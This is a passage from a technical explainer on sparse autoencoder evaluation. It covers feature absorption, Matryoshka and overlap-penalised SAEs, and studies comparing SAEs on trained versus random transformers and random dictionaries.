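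TopK's cut-off explains much of this silence. At a high k, the last latents to qualify score only slightly higher than those that just miss, and a small change in wording can reverse their order. One rare latent ranked 128th on a text, the last active place at k = 128. On a paraphrase with the same meaning, it ranked 155th and went silent. Among active latents closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

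Huang and colleagues added a training term for latents that are active on the original text, which keeps them ranked above their competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs, rare-latent sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The gain was small on Qwen2.5 1.5B, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

These figures don't measure absorption, and they may not apply to ordinary use because the team averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before passing them to the SAE, which normally processes one token at a time. Also, a latent that tracks a particular word should go silent when a paraphrase removes that word. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a higher L0 fully solves the problem. It also fits the earlier finding that SAEs with a larger k agree less across seeds.

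### What the remedies fix

In a Matryoshka SAE, a child latent outside a smaller dictionary can't make up for a silent parent latent inside it, because the smaller dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own. On a token containing both features, its squared error is 2 if the parent stays silent and 1 if the parent fires. With λ at 0.1, the extra error from staying silent is several times larger than the sparsity penalty it avoids.

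In a test with known features, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* found that a standard SAE's parent latent went silent when a child was active, but a Matryoshka SAE's did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs have substantially less absorption than other designs and competitive reconstruction. They take more computation to train because they produce several reconstructions.

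Matryoshka SAEs also bring back hedging. The first part of the dictionary is in effect a very small SAE, so its latents pick up pieces of features that appear only in later parts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. In an artificial example, they made the two errors roughly cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. But one setting can't balance every parent and child, because the right weight depends on how often they occur together.

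A milder form of absorption also remains. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that when parent and child latents are both active, the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger, even in Matryoshka SAEs. A test that only checks whether the parent fired would miss this. The paper suggests that a less sparse SAE with consistent hierarchies could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

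Another approach, used in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), penalises overlap between decoder vectors by adding their squared dot products to the loss of a TopK SAE. It aims to let people change one feature without disturbing others. The penalty should also discourage absorption, because the absorbing child vector in the table has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent, while the correct child vector has 0.

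With an L1 penalty, though, the overlap penalty can't remove absorption completely. If the child vector contains only a small amount of the parent, halving that amount roughly halves the reduction in the sparsity loss but cuts the overlap penalty to about a quarter. Some small amount therefore always lowers the total loss. The overlap penalty could also do harm if the model's own features overlap, as they did in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, because it would push the latents away from the correct directions.

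### Using silence as evidence

These failures matter most when someone uses a latent to show that a concept is absent. An auditor might run a model on thousands of texts, see that a latent labelled "deception" never fires, and conclude that the model never represented deception. Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where people need a latent to track the concept fully.

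A high average recall doesn't justify the auditor's conclusion, because misses caused by absorption aren't random. If a latent missed 5% of cases at random, the chance of it missing two independent cases would be 0.25%, and with more cases it would soon be very unlikely to miss them all. But if a latent for financial fraud has absorbed the deception direction, the deception latent can stay silent on every case of financial fraud, however many the auditor tries. Recall measured on other kinds of deception wouldn't reveal this.

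Autointerp scores are also unlikely to reveal the gap. An explanation such as "words starting with S" is correct for nearly all the passages where the latent fires, and a random sample of passages where it doesn't fire will seldom include the S words it misses. Finding them requires deliberately searching passages that contain the concept, preferably in many specific versions.

Absorption leaves the information in the SAE, so an auditor could also monitor the specific latents that have absorbed the concept, but would need to know which ones they are. Adding up every latent's contribution along a probe direction would include theirs without having to identify them. But training the probe requires labelled examples, and avoiding that requirement was one of the main reasons to use an SAE.

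## Would a transformer that has learned nothing pass the same tests?

Autointerp scores can miss gaps in a latent. More fundamentally, a latent might score well even if the language model had learned nothing. To find out how much of a score depends on learning, researchers train SAEs on a network with random weights and score them the same way.

### A control from image recognition

The idea comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change a great deal, but the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. These methods mostly picked out edges in the image, so their maps still showed the outline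 of the object, which had made them look convincing in the first place.

The same reasoning applies to SAE scores. Suppose that 90% of latents from a trained network score well, and so do 85% of latents from a random one (both figures are invented). Someone who gives a latent a 50% chance of reflecting learning, and then sees that it scores well, should raise that probability only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or 51%, so the score is almost no evidence. If only 10% of the random network's latents scored well, a good score would raise it to 90%.

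### Five versions of one model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step-0 | random, as before training | random, as before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the trained mean and variance |
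| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | trained | random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Control | new noise for every token | trained |

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to each token before the first layer. The comparison uses several random versions of the model because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. A step-0 model, which has had no training, might behave differently from a trained one only because its weights are on a different scale. The re-randomised versions keep the mean and variance of every weight matrix but destroy the arrangement of the weights. They resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models.

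The control keeps the trained weights but replaces each word in the text with a random vector, a different one each time the word occurs. No description of the words can then predict when a latent will fire, so the score should be close to guessing, which makes the control an easy baseline to beat.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on each version, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia 1B and every fourth layer of Pythia 6.9B. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct explained these latents and then scored the explanations by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

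### Trained and random networks score alike

In most settings, the trained and random versions had similar scores, and both scored far above the control. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fell with depth whether or not the weights were trained. In Pythia 1B, they did not decline overall. In Pythia 6.9B, the trained version's scores dropped in the later layers, where a language model's most abstract features ought to be.

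Explained variance, a common measure of reconstruction, was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions and often far lower for the control. Another common measure is how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. This is meaningless for a random network, which predicts text very badly in either case, so the comparison leaves out one of the better tests of whether an SAE has kept what the model uses.

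A sample of 100 latents can't reveal small differences. If the scores of individual latents typically vary by 0.2 around their mean, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.02, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of nearly 0.03. A gap of a few hundredths at a single layer could easily go unnoticed. But a large gap would have shown up in at least one of the many layers and models tested. Heap and colleagues also repeated the measurements on Pythia 70M with five seeds.

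The pattern also held when they scored explanations by detection instead of fuzzing, when they trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million (on two of the models), and when they changed the dictionary size and the number of active latents on Pythia 160M. Another variation showed a problem with autointerp scores even without a random network. On Pythia 1B, the team trained deliberately poor SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. Their explained variance was clearly worse than that of the full-sized SAEs, but their autointerp scores were similar.

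The scores do reflect some faults. When the team trained SAEs for Pythia 1B on only one million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones.

### One word, several meanings

The latents themselves help to explain the result. Heap and colleagues published a random sample from Pythia 6.9B with the passages on which each latent fired most strongly. In all nine examples from the random versions, those passages have a single token in common:

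- A latent at layer 20 fired on "Stark" in the name of a Mississippi town (Starkville), in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark".
- One at layer 12 fired on "trainers" when it meant tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes.
- One at layer 28 fired on the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov.

These latents are easy to describe but unrelated to meaning. A random network can produce them because the residual stream starts as the token's embedding and each layer adds to it. Every "Stark" token starts with the same embedding, so the activations for "Stark" probably stay close together at every depth, and an SAE can assign a latent to them. An explanation that just names the token will then predict almost perfectly when the latent fires.

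The explanations often did not name the token. The explanation for the "Stark" latent referred to people or entities with authority over something. Another latent fired on "small", and its explanation was about adjectives describing size. A reader who saw only that explanation would conclude that the network had a concept of size, when it had no concepts.

The three examples from the trained model are more varied. One latent, at layer 0, fired on "Security", which is as simple as anything in the random networks. One at layer 8 fired on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and its explanation mentions economic growth and business. One at layer 12 fired on pieces of code and technical text, and its explanation is a vague one about punctuation and grammar. Three latents are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that the average score does not reflect this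 variety.

Two SAEs with very different latents can have the same average score. Suppose a trained network's SAE has 50 single-token latents that score 0.95 and 50 latents for broader concepts that score 0.75, while a random network's SAE has 75 single-token latents that score 0.95 and 25 uninterpretable ones that score 0.55. Both average 0.85, but only the trained network's SAE has latents for broader concepts.

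### Counting the words a latent responds to

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the token entropy of each latent. They took the passages used to write its explanation and added up its activation on each distinct token. If p(v) is the share of the total that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that fires only on "Stark" has p = 1 for that token and an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.08. If 90% of the activation falls on one token and ten others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.56. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 1, 8 and 1.7 in these three cases.

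The trained and random networks did differ on this measure. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent ideas that many words can express. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which analysed 3.5 million latents from five models, likewise reports that latents for a single token are concentrated in layer 0.

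High entropy alone is no sign of abstraction. The control had consistently high entropy, because latents that respond to noise fire on arbitrary words. A latent for a broad concept should fire on many different tokens and also have an explanation that predicts where it fires. When Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other for Pythia 6.9B, the versions separated:

| Version | Entropy and autointerp score |
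|---|---|
| Control | high entropy, low scores |
| Random | the more tokens a latent fires on, the worse its score |
| Trained | a weaker link, with some latents high on both |

The latents that score high on both measures are the paper's best evidence that SAEs find something a model has learned. These latents were already in the samples used to compute the averages.

Entropy can still be misleading for individual latents. If the layer 8 latent fires on "Development" only after "Economic", it depends on context, but its entropy is almost as low as that of the "Stark" latent. A latent for one word can also have fairly high entropy if the capitalised, plural and misspelled forms are separate tokens. It would help to check whether a latent fires on only some occurrences of a token, depending on the meaning.

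Even a true single-token latent in a trained model may combine several more specific features. In their smallest dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled them, because the model had simpler ways to make predictions from a single token. In larger dictionaries, the "P" latent split into several that fired on "P" in different contexts and had different effects on the model's output.

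### Where the structure comes from

An SAE can reconstruct activations well only if they have some sparse structure, and a random network has learned none. Heap and colleagues suggest that the random network may preserve sparse structure already in the text, or that it may add structure of its own.

The argument for preservation is simple when a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. If the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

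Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list of strengths z is unchanged, so the data are exactly as sparse as before. Only the directions have changed, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, suppose W adds half of the second coordinate to the first. Then d₁ = (1, 0) stays the same, d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) moves to about (−0.07, 0.87), and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) moves to about (−0.93, −0.87). An activation that contained only feature 2 now lies along the new second direction, and an SAE can find that direction.

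Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so the team passed three sparse features, compressed into two dimensions, through a small random network with a ReLU. The output still had a distinct arm for each feature, and fewer points lay between the arms than before. This hinted that the network might sharpen the structure as well as preserve it.

They tested that by comparing a larger artificial dataset, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time, to Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At the same explained variance, SAEs described the structured data much more sparsely than the noise. They then passed both datasets through a random two-layer network and trained new SAEs on the outputs. Most of the difference disappeared, because SAEs could now describe the processed noise sparsely too. A random network's outputs seem to be fairly sparse whatever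 the input.

If random networks only preserve structure already in the text, an SAE trained on one finds something real about the text. If they create structure, an SAE can find sparse directions that reflect neither the text nor anything the model has learned. Good reconstruction from few latents would then be weaker evidence of real features than it seems.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. Their evidence on real word vectors is mixed. GloVe vectors, which represent words by the other words they appear with, were easier to describe sparsely than matching noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data, and a random network made both easier.

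Preservation seems to explain most of the result for Pythia. Token identity is very sparse, because only one of roughly 50,000 tokens is present at each position. Before the first layer, an activation is just that token's embedding, so an SAE with one latent per token could reconstruct it perfectly with a single active latent, even if the embeddings were random. The SAEs for Pythia 6.9B had about five latents per vocabulary token. The residual stream also carries the original embedding forward, whereas the artificial experiments used only the output of a feedforward network. The single-token examples fit this account but don't rule out some added structure.

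### Controls that told the networks apart

Bricken and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion in 2023 from their own control, the SAE trained on a one-layer model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team found no sensible explanation for these. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

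The two findings are compatible. Both teams found single-token latents in random networks, but Bricken and colleagues set these aside and looked at the rest, while the other team's average autointerp score counts them as complete successes. This is enough to explain why one team saw a clear difference and the other didn't, though the SAEs also differed. The earlier one was trained on neuron activations from a single feedforward layer, and the later ones on the residual streams of much deeper models.

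A score based on known facts can avoid this problem. Heap and colleagues point to a contrary result in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), in which Karvonen and colleagues used models trained on chess and Othello games. A game transcript lists only moves, but anyone who knows the rules can work out where every piece is. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore check whether latents corresponded to facts about the board, such as a knight on a particular square. Latents from SAEs trained on these models matched such facts much better than latents from SAEs trained on models with random weights.

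Recovering the state of the board is a harder test because a single token rarely determines it. A move can show where one piece has just landed, and a random network preserves that information. Working out the rest of the board requires combining many earlier moves, which the model has to learn to do. Ordinary text has no equally complete list of facts to check against, so this test is difficult to repeat on a general language model.

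Researchers can test whether SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same latents without using any labels. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their SAE training on a randomly initialised GPT-2. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. A large share of latents had been stable across seeds on the trained GPT-2, but this share fell sharply on the random one, where unstable latents dominated over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Many latents from the random network still had high detection scores, so their explanations gave little indication that the latents would disappear with a new seed.

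This result is encouraging for SAEs, because a property that researchers want for other reasons also separates trained from random networks. The cause of the collapse is less clear. If a random network's latents mostly detect single tokens, and each token has a fixed embedding, two SAEs should be able to find the same latents. But the dictionary had only 16,384 latents, about a third the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, so different runs may have grouped or selected tokens differently. Each SAE also had to use 64 latents on every token, probably far more than it needed to identify the token, and the extra ones may have fitted noise.

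If that is right, a dictionary that is larger than the vocabulary and has fewer active latents might be stable even on a random network. Repeating the experiment with the settings that Heap and colleagues used for Pythia 6.9B would test this. Until then, a latent's high stability does not prove that the model learned it, although low stability is still a useful warning.

### A narrower claim under a new title

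Heap and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which describes a failure of the scores. They first released it in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Readers could take that earlier title to mean that SAEs find meaning where there is none, and that their latents in trained models are therefore artefacts.

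The claims in the abstract also changed. In the first version, Heap and colleagues reported that trained and random transformers give similarly interpretable latents across model sizes and layers. In the ICLR version, they say that the scores are similar "in many settings". They add that high average scores don't by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and computes with, and they call the usual measures useful but insufficient.

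The narrower claim is well supported, but the broader reading never followed from the data. Latents could differ despite having similar scores, and the entropy results show that they do. Anyone arguing that latents in trained models are artefacts would have to explain why some of them respond to many different words in a way that a single description predicts. The random versions of Pythia 6.9B did not produce such latents.

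The recommendation is to run a random network as a routine baseline and to develop measures of abstraction. Subtracting the random network's average score from the trained network's would not be enough. In the invented example where both averages are 0.85, the difference is zero even though half of the trained network's latents stand for broader concepts. A fairer comparison would match latents by how many tokens they respond to, then compare explanation scores among those that respond to many.

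## Would a dictionary of random directions score as well as a trained one?

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained language models. The opposite control uses a trained language model but prevents part of the SAE from learning. If an SAE built on random directions scores as well as an ordinary one, the scores can't show that training found directions the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues ran this control on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and also tested whether SAEs recover features planted in artificial data. They posted the paper in February 2026 and later narrowed its conclusion in a revision.

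### Recovering planted features

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 features, each pointing in a random direction. About 20 features were present in each activation, independently of one another and at strengths that varied around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. Earlier tests on artificial data mostly used about two latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is more typical of SAEs for language models.

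A feature counted as recovered if at least one decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By the chance formula used to compare seeds, the nearest of 3,200 random directions would reach only about 0.4. The team tested four SAE designs:

| SAE type | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
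| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of the 3,200, yet they explained 67% of the variance. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with directions that are nearly all wrong, even when it has the right number of latents and the right sparsity. TopK found almost every feature, so the data weren't simply too hard. Its contrast with BatchTopK is surprising because the two designs are so similar.

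The long-tailed data more closely resembles what researchers see in language models. Its most common features appear in about 6% of activations and its rarest in about 3 per million. On this data, the three weaker designs explained about 71% of the variance and recovered almost none but the most common features.

This result looks worse if we count features than if we count how often they occur. The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common 9% of features cover the top 0.4 of a power of ten and account for 1 − 10^−0.4, or 60%, of all occurrences. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%. That might be enough for someone who wants a summary of typical activations, but an auditor looking for a rare kind of behaviour needs the missing features.

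The small number of dimensions also makes the test harsh. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, so twenty features at strength 1 produce a false signal of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 along the direction of an absent feature. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent features would therefore appear at strength 1 or more, twice as many as are present.

With 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, and 160 of 73,728 features present, the same calculation gives about five false signals and 160 real ones. The artificial problem may therefore be harder than the real one, even with the same number of latents per dimension. However, real features are correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery no easier. TopK also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features.

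Another artificial test suggests that training teaches an SAE something about the true directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started a slower method from trained SAE decoders. This method alternates between improving the dictionary and searching for sparse feature strengths. With a TopK decoder, it started at 0.87 on a measure of agreement with the true features, where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.94 within five rounds. With a random dictionary, it started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. ReLU and JumpReLU decoders gave a smaller head start. The paper still calls the SAE decoder a poor dictionary on its own.

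### Freezing part of a real SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder vector can turn during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees.
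- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

All three baselines learn something, which affects how to interpret their results. Some scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Only the frozen-encoder baseline has random detectors. The two decoder baselines can still train their encoders, so their latents can become good detectors even if their decoder vectors are useless.

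The random directions can also carry some information about the data. For the frozen decoder, the team tried two ways of choosing them and reports the better result. One spreads the directions evenly, and the other favours the parts of the space where Gemma's activations vary most. The second raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 in the main setting.

That setting is layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with BatchTopK SAEs that have 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The team also tested JumpReLU SAEs, layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and gave the ordinary and restricted versions the same starting weights and data order.

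### Scoring an edit

The team used four scores that researchers commonly cite as evidence for SAEs. The first is explained variance. The autointerp score is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at detection, on 100 passages for each of 200 randomly chosen latents. For sparse probing, the team took a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and picked the latent whose average activation differed most between examples with and without it. They then trained a simple classifier on that latent alone. Guessing gives 0.5 on both autointerp and probing.

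The fourth score comes from RAVEL, a benchmark for editing what a model treats as true of something. It tests whether a researcher can change one attribute of a city, for example, without changing the others:

1. The SAE encodes the model's activation for "Paris" and its activation for "Tokyo".
2. The researchers train a mask that selects which of the latent values for Paris to replace with those for Tokyo.
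3. The SAE decodes the edited latents, and the researchers put the result back into the model.
4. They measure how often the target attribute changes (the model now places Paris in Japan) and how often the other attributes stay the same (people in Paris still speak French). The final score is the average of the two.

An edit that changes the country 60% of the time and preserves the other attributes 84% of the time would score 0.72. But an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it never changes the country and always preserves everything else. Replacing the whole activation could also score about 0.5, by always changing the country and never preserving the other attributes. So a score of 0.55 is close to failure, although it might look respectable next to 0.72.

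The mask is trained on labelled examples, so a good editing score doesn't come from the dictionary alone. Even with a poor dictionary, editing some combination of latents might change the country and little else.

### A different winner for each score

These are the results in the main setting, where the paper gives an average autointerp score only for the fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Autointerp | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
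|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | not stated | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | not stated | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in autointerp (0.87 vs 0.90), probing (0.69 vs 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs 0.72). Each baseline figure is the best score among the three restricted SAEs. The autointerp and editing figures come from the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing figure comes from the one with the frozen decoder.

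No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder does well at probing, but its editing score is only 0.054 above the score for doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE but is worse at probing. The trained SAE also has the highest explained variance, a measure the abstract leaves out of its comparison.

The probing results still support the paper's main concern. The trained SAE's best latent scores 0.221 above guessing. The frozen encoder's best latent, whose direction was never trained, scores 0.138 above guessing, or 62% as much. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 random directions, some will happen to separate positive from negative examples, and the benchmark selects the best one. A moderately good probing score for one selected latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned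 the concept.

The team probed with five latents in case a concept was spread over a group of latents instead of having its own. Across the six combinations of SAE type, model and layer, the best baseline scored between 3.0% and 7.9% below the trained SAE. The test could still miss concepts that need many more than five latents, such as the curves that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

### How a random direction can seem meaningful

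Some latents in the restricted SAEs respond to quite abstract concepts. One in a soft-frozen SAE fired on expressions about future events and deadlines, and another on words for kindness and other positive traits. A latent with a frozen encoder fired on names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues chose these examples from the top-scoring latents, so they aren't typical. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on autointerp, which the researchers call a modest fraction.

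Unlike the "Stark" latent in a random transformer, these latents are computed from the activations of a trained language model. A latent with a random encoder direction fires on the activations that lie farthest along that direction. If Gemma places the names of sports teams close together, those names may account for most of the activations farthest along a few random directions. Such a latent would reflect something Gemma had learned, but Gemma wouldn't use its direction. A good explanation of a latent is therefore not enough to establish that Gemma uses the latent's direction.

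In a less formal test on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, the team compared the images that activated latents in published SAEs and in completely untrained ones. Some trained latents showed clearer concepts than untrained ones in two of the four layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two, so the difference wasn't always clear.

### How often training wins

Korznikov and colleagues trained each kind of SAE with three seeds and tested whether the ordinary version did significantly better. They compared it with five restricted versions in each of the six combinations of SAE type, model and layer, which gives 30 comparisons per score. There are five versions because they tried both ways of choosing random directions for the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder:

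| Score | Against fully frozen parts | Against soft-frozen decoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 30 of 30 |
| Probing, one latent | 19 of 24 | 2 of 6 | 21 of 30 |
| Editing | 20 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 20 of 30 |

Trained dictionaries therefore scored better than random ones in most of the comparisons. They did not score significantly better in 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, which is nearly a third, although the paper describes it as roughly a quarter.

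The two SAEs may still differ in quality even though the difference in their scores isn't significant, especially with only three seeds. In the main setting, the standard deviation of the probing score across seeds was 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen decoder. With that much variation, the difference would have to reach about 0.04 to be significant, and the observed difference was 0.029. Some ties do look real, however. For JumpReLU SAEs at the same layer, the trained version scored 0.704 and a frozen decoder with evenly spread directions scored 0.702.

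All three totals also include the trained SAE's easy win over one of the frozen decoders for Llama. That decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, so its training had evidently failed.

The editing scores are informative only at layer 12 of Gemma. At layer 19 and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52, all so close to the score for doing nothing that a tie or a win there is weak evidence. At layer 12, the trained SAEs did significantly better than all eight versions with fully frozen parts, but no better than the two soft-frozen ones. So the claim that random SAEs edit as well as trained ones depends on whether the soft-frozen decoder counts as random.

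### How much a soft-frozen vector can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder has practically no chance of representing a given feature. For a decoder vector to point exactly at the feature, its random starting direction must already have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In n dimensions, the chance of this is at most

exp(−n × 0.8² / 2)

With 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a single starting direction is close enough is exp(−737), or about 10⁻³²⁰. The chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions is close enough is still below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline's scores must come from clever combinations of nearly fixed random directions.

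The calculation is correct for a vector that points exactly at the feature, but a vector can learn a lot about a feature without doing so. Suppose r is the random starting direction and f is a true feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training could move the decoder vector to

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

This vector also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with r, which the rule allows, and 0.6 with f. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so w is about 29 times as similar to f as a random direction would be, though still below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

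The encoder has no such restriction, so it could learn to fire whenever f is present. The decoder would then add a substantial amount of f to the reconstruction, but it would also add 0.8r, an error that other latents would have to cancel. This may be one reason the soft-frozen SAE reconstructs less accurately.

The team also tried stricter limits. The frozen decoder with evenly spread directions is the extreme case, where the vectors can't turn at all:

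| Minimum similarity with the start | Highest similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 reduced explained variance by 0.094 but had only a small effect on probing and editing. Korznikov and colleagues see this as further evidence that the probing and editing scores are insensitive to what the decoder has learned. The probing result is expected, because that score depends on when latents fire, and the encoder was trained without constraint in every row.

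The last step of the table matters more for editing. A limit of 0.95 lets each vector turn by at most 18 degrees, but it raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681 and explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691. A vector that turns 18 degrees can have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, which is 15 times the chance level, and all 73,728 vectors can do this at once. These turns may therefore contain much of what the SAE learned, although the paper calls them vanishingly small.

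Researchers could check whether the soft-frozen baseline is really random by removing the starting direction from each soft-frozen vector and comparing what remains with the decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE. If the remainders resemble those decoder vectors, the baseline has learned some of the same features. If they don't, the case for calling it random would be much stronger.

### Do ordinary SAEs stay near their random start?

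The soft-frozen baseline tests the idea of lazy training, in which a network reduces its loss through small adjustments and its weights stay close to their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that SAEs train this way after tracking a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, not far below its final value of 0.86, while most decoder vectors had barely turned. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82 and the vectors' similarities with their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8.

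This shows that good reconstruction comes early, before most directions have changed much. The remaining 90% of training could still turn the vectors much further, and the soft-frozen results suggest that it does. The 0.8 limit lowered explained variance in all six combinations, by 7% to 13%. If an ordinary SAE finished training with every decoder vector within that limit, a soft-frozen SAE could have matched its explained variance.

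Retraining studies also suggest that decoder vectors move away from their random starting directions. In Liu's arithmetic model, dictionaries from different seeds kept growing more alike long after reconstruction had levelled off. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the share of stable latents keeps growing with more training data, though ever more slowly. Separate runs probably wouldn't become more alike if their decoder vectors stayed close to unrelated random starting directions. Training may be lazy at first, with decoder vectors staying near where they started, and the dictionaries may learn shared directions more slowly later.

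The "fully trained" SAEs in this comparison may not have been far into that later phase. They had about 6,800 training tokens per latent on Gemma, while Paulo and Belrose used about 244,000 on Pythia 160M. Longer training might widen the gap between ordinary SAEs and the baselines, but nobody has shown this for the four scores.

### From SAEs to their scores

In the February 2026 abstract of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They went further in a short summary, describing SAEs as barely better than random baselines. Their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference instead claims that current evaluation metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The February abstract also said that SAEs in general recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, while the ICML abstract says this of three of the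 four designs. The latest version of the paper says that it isn't "a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

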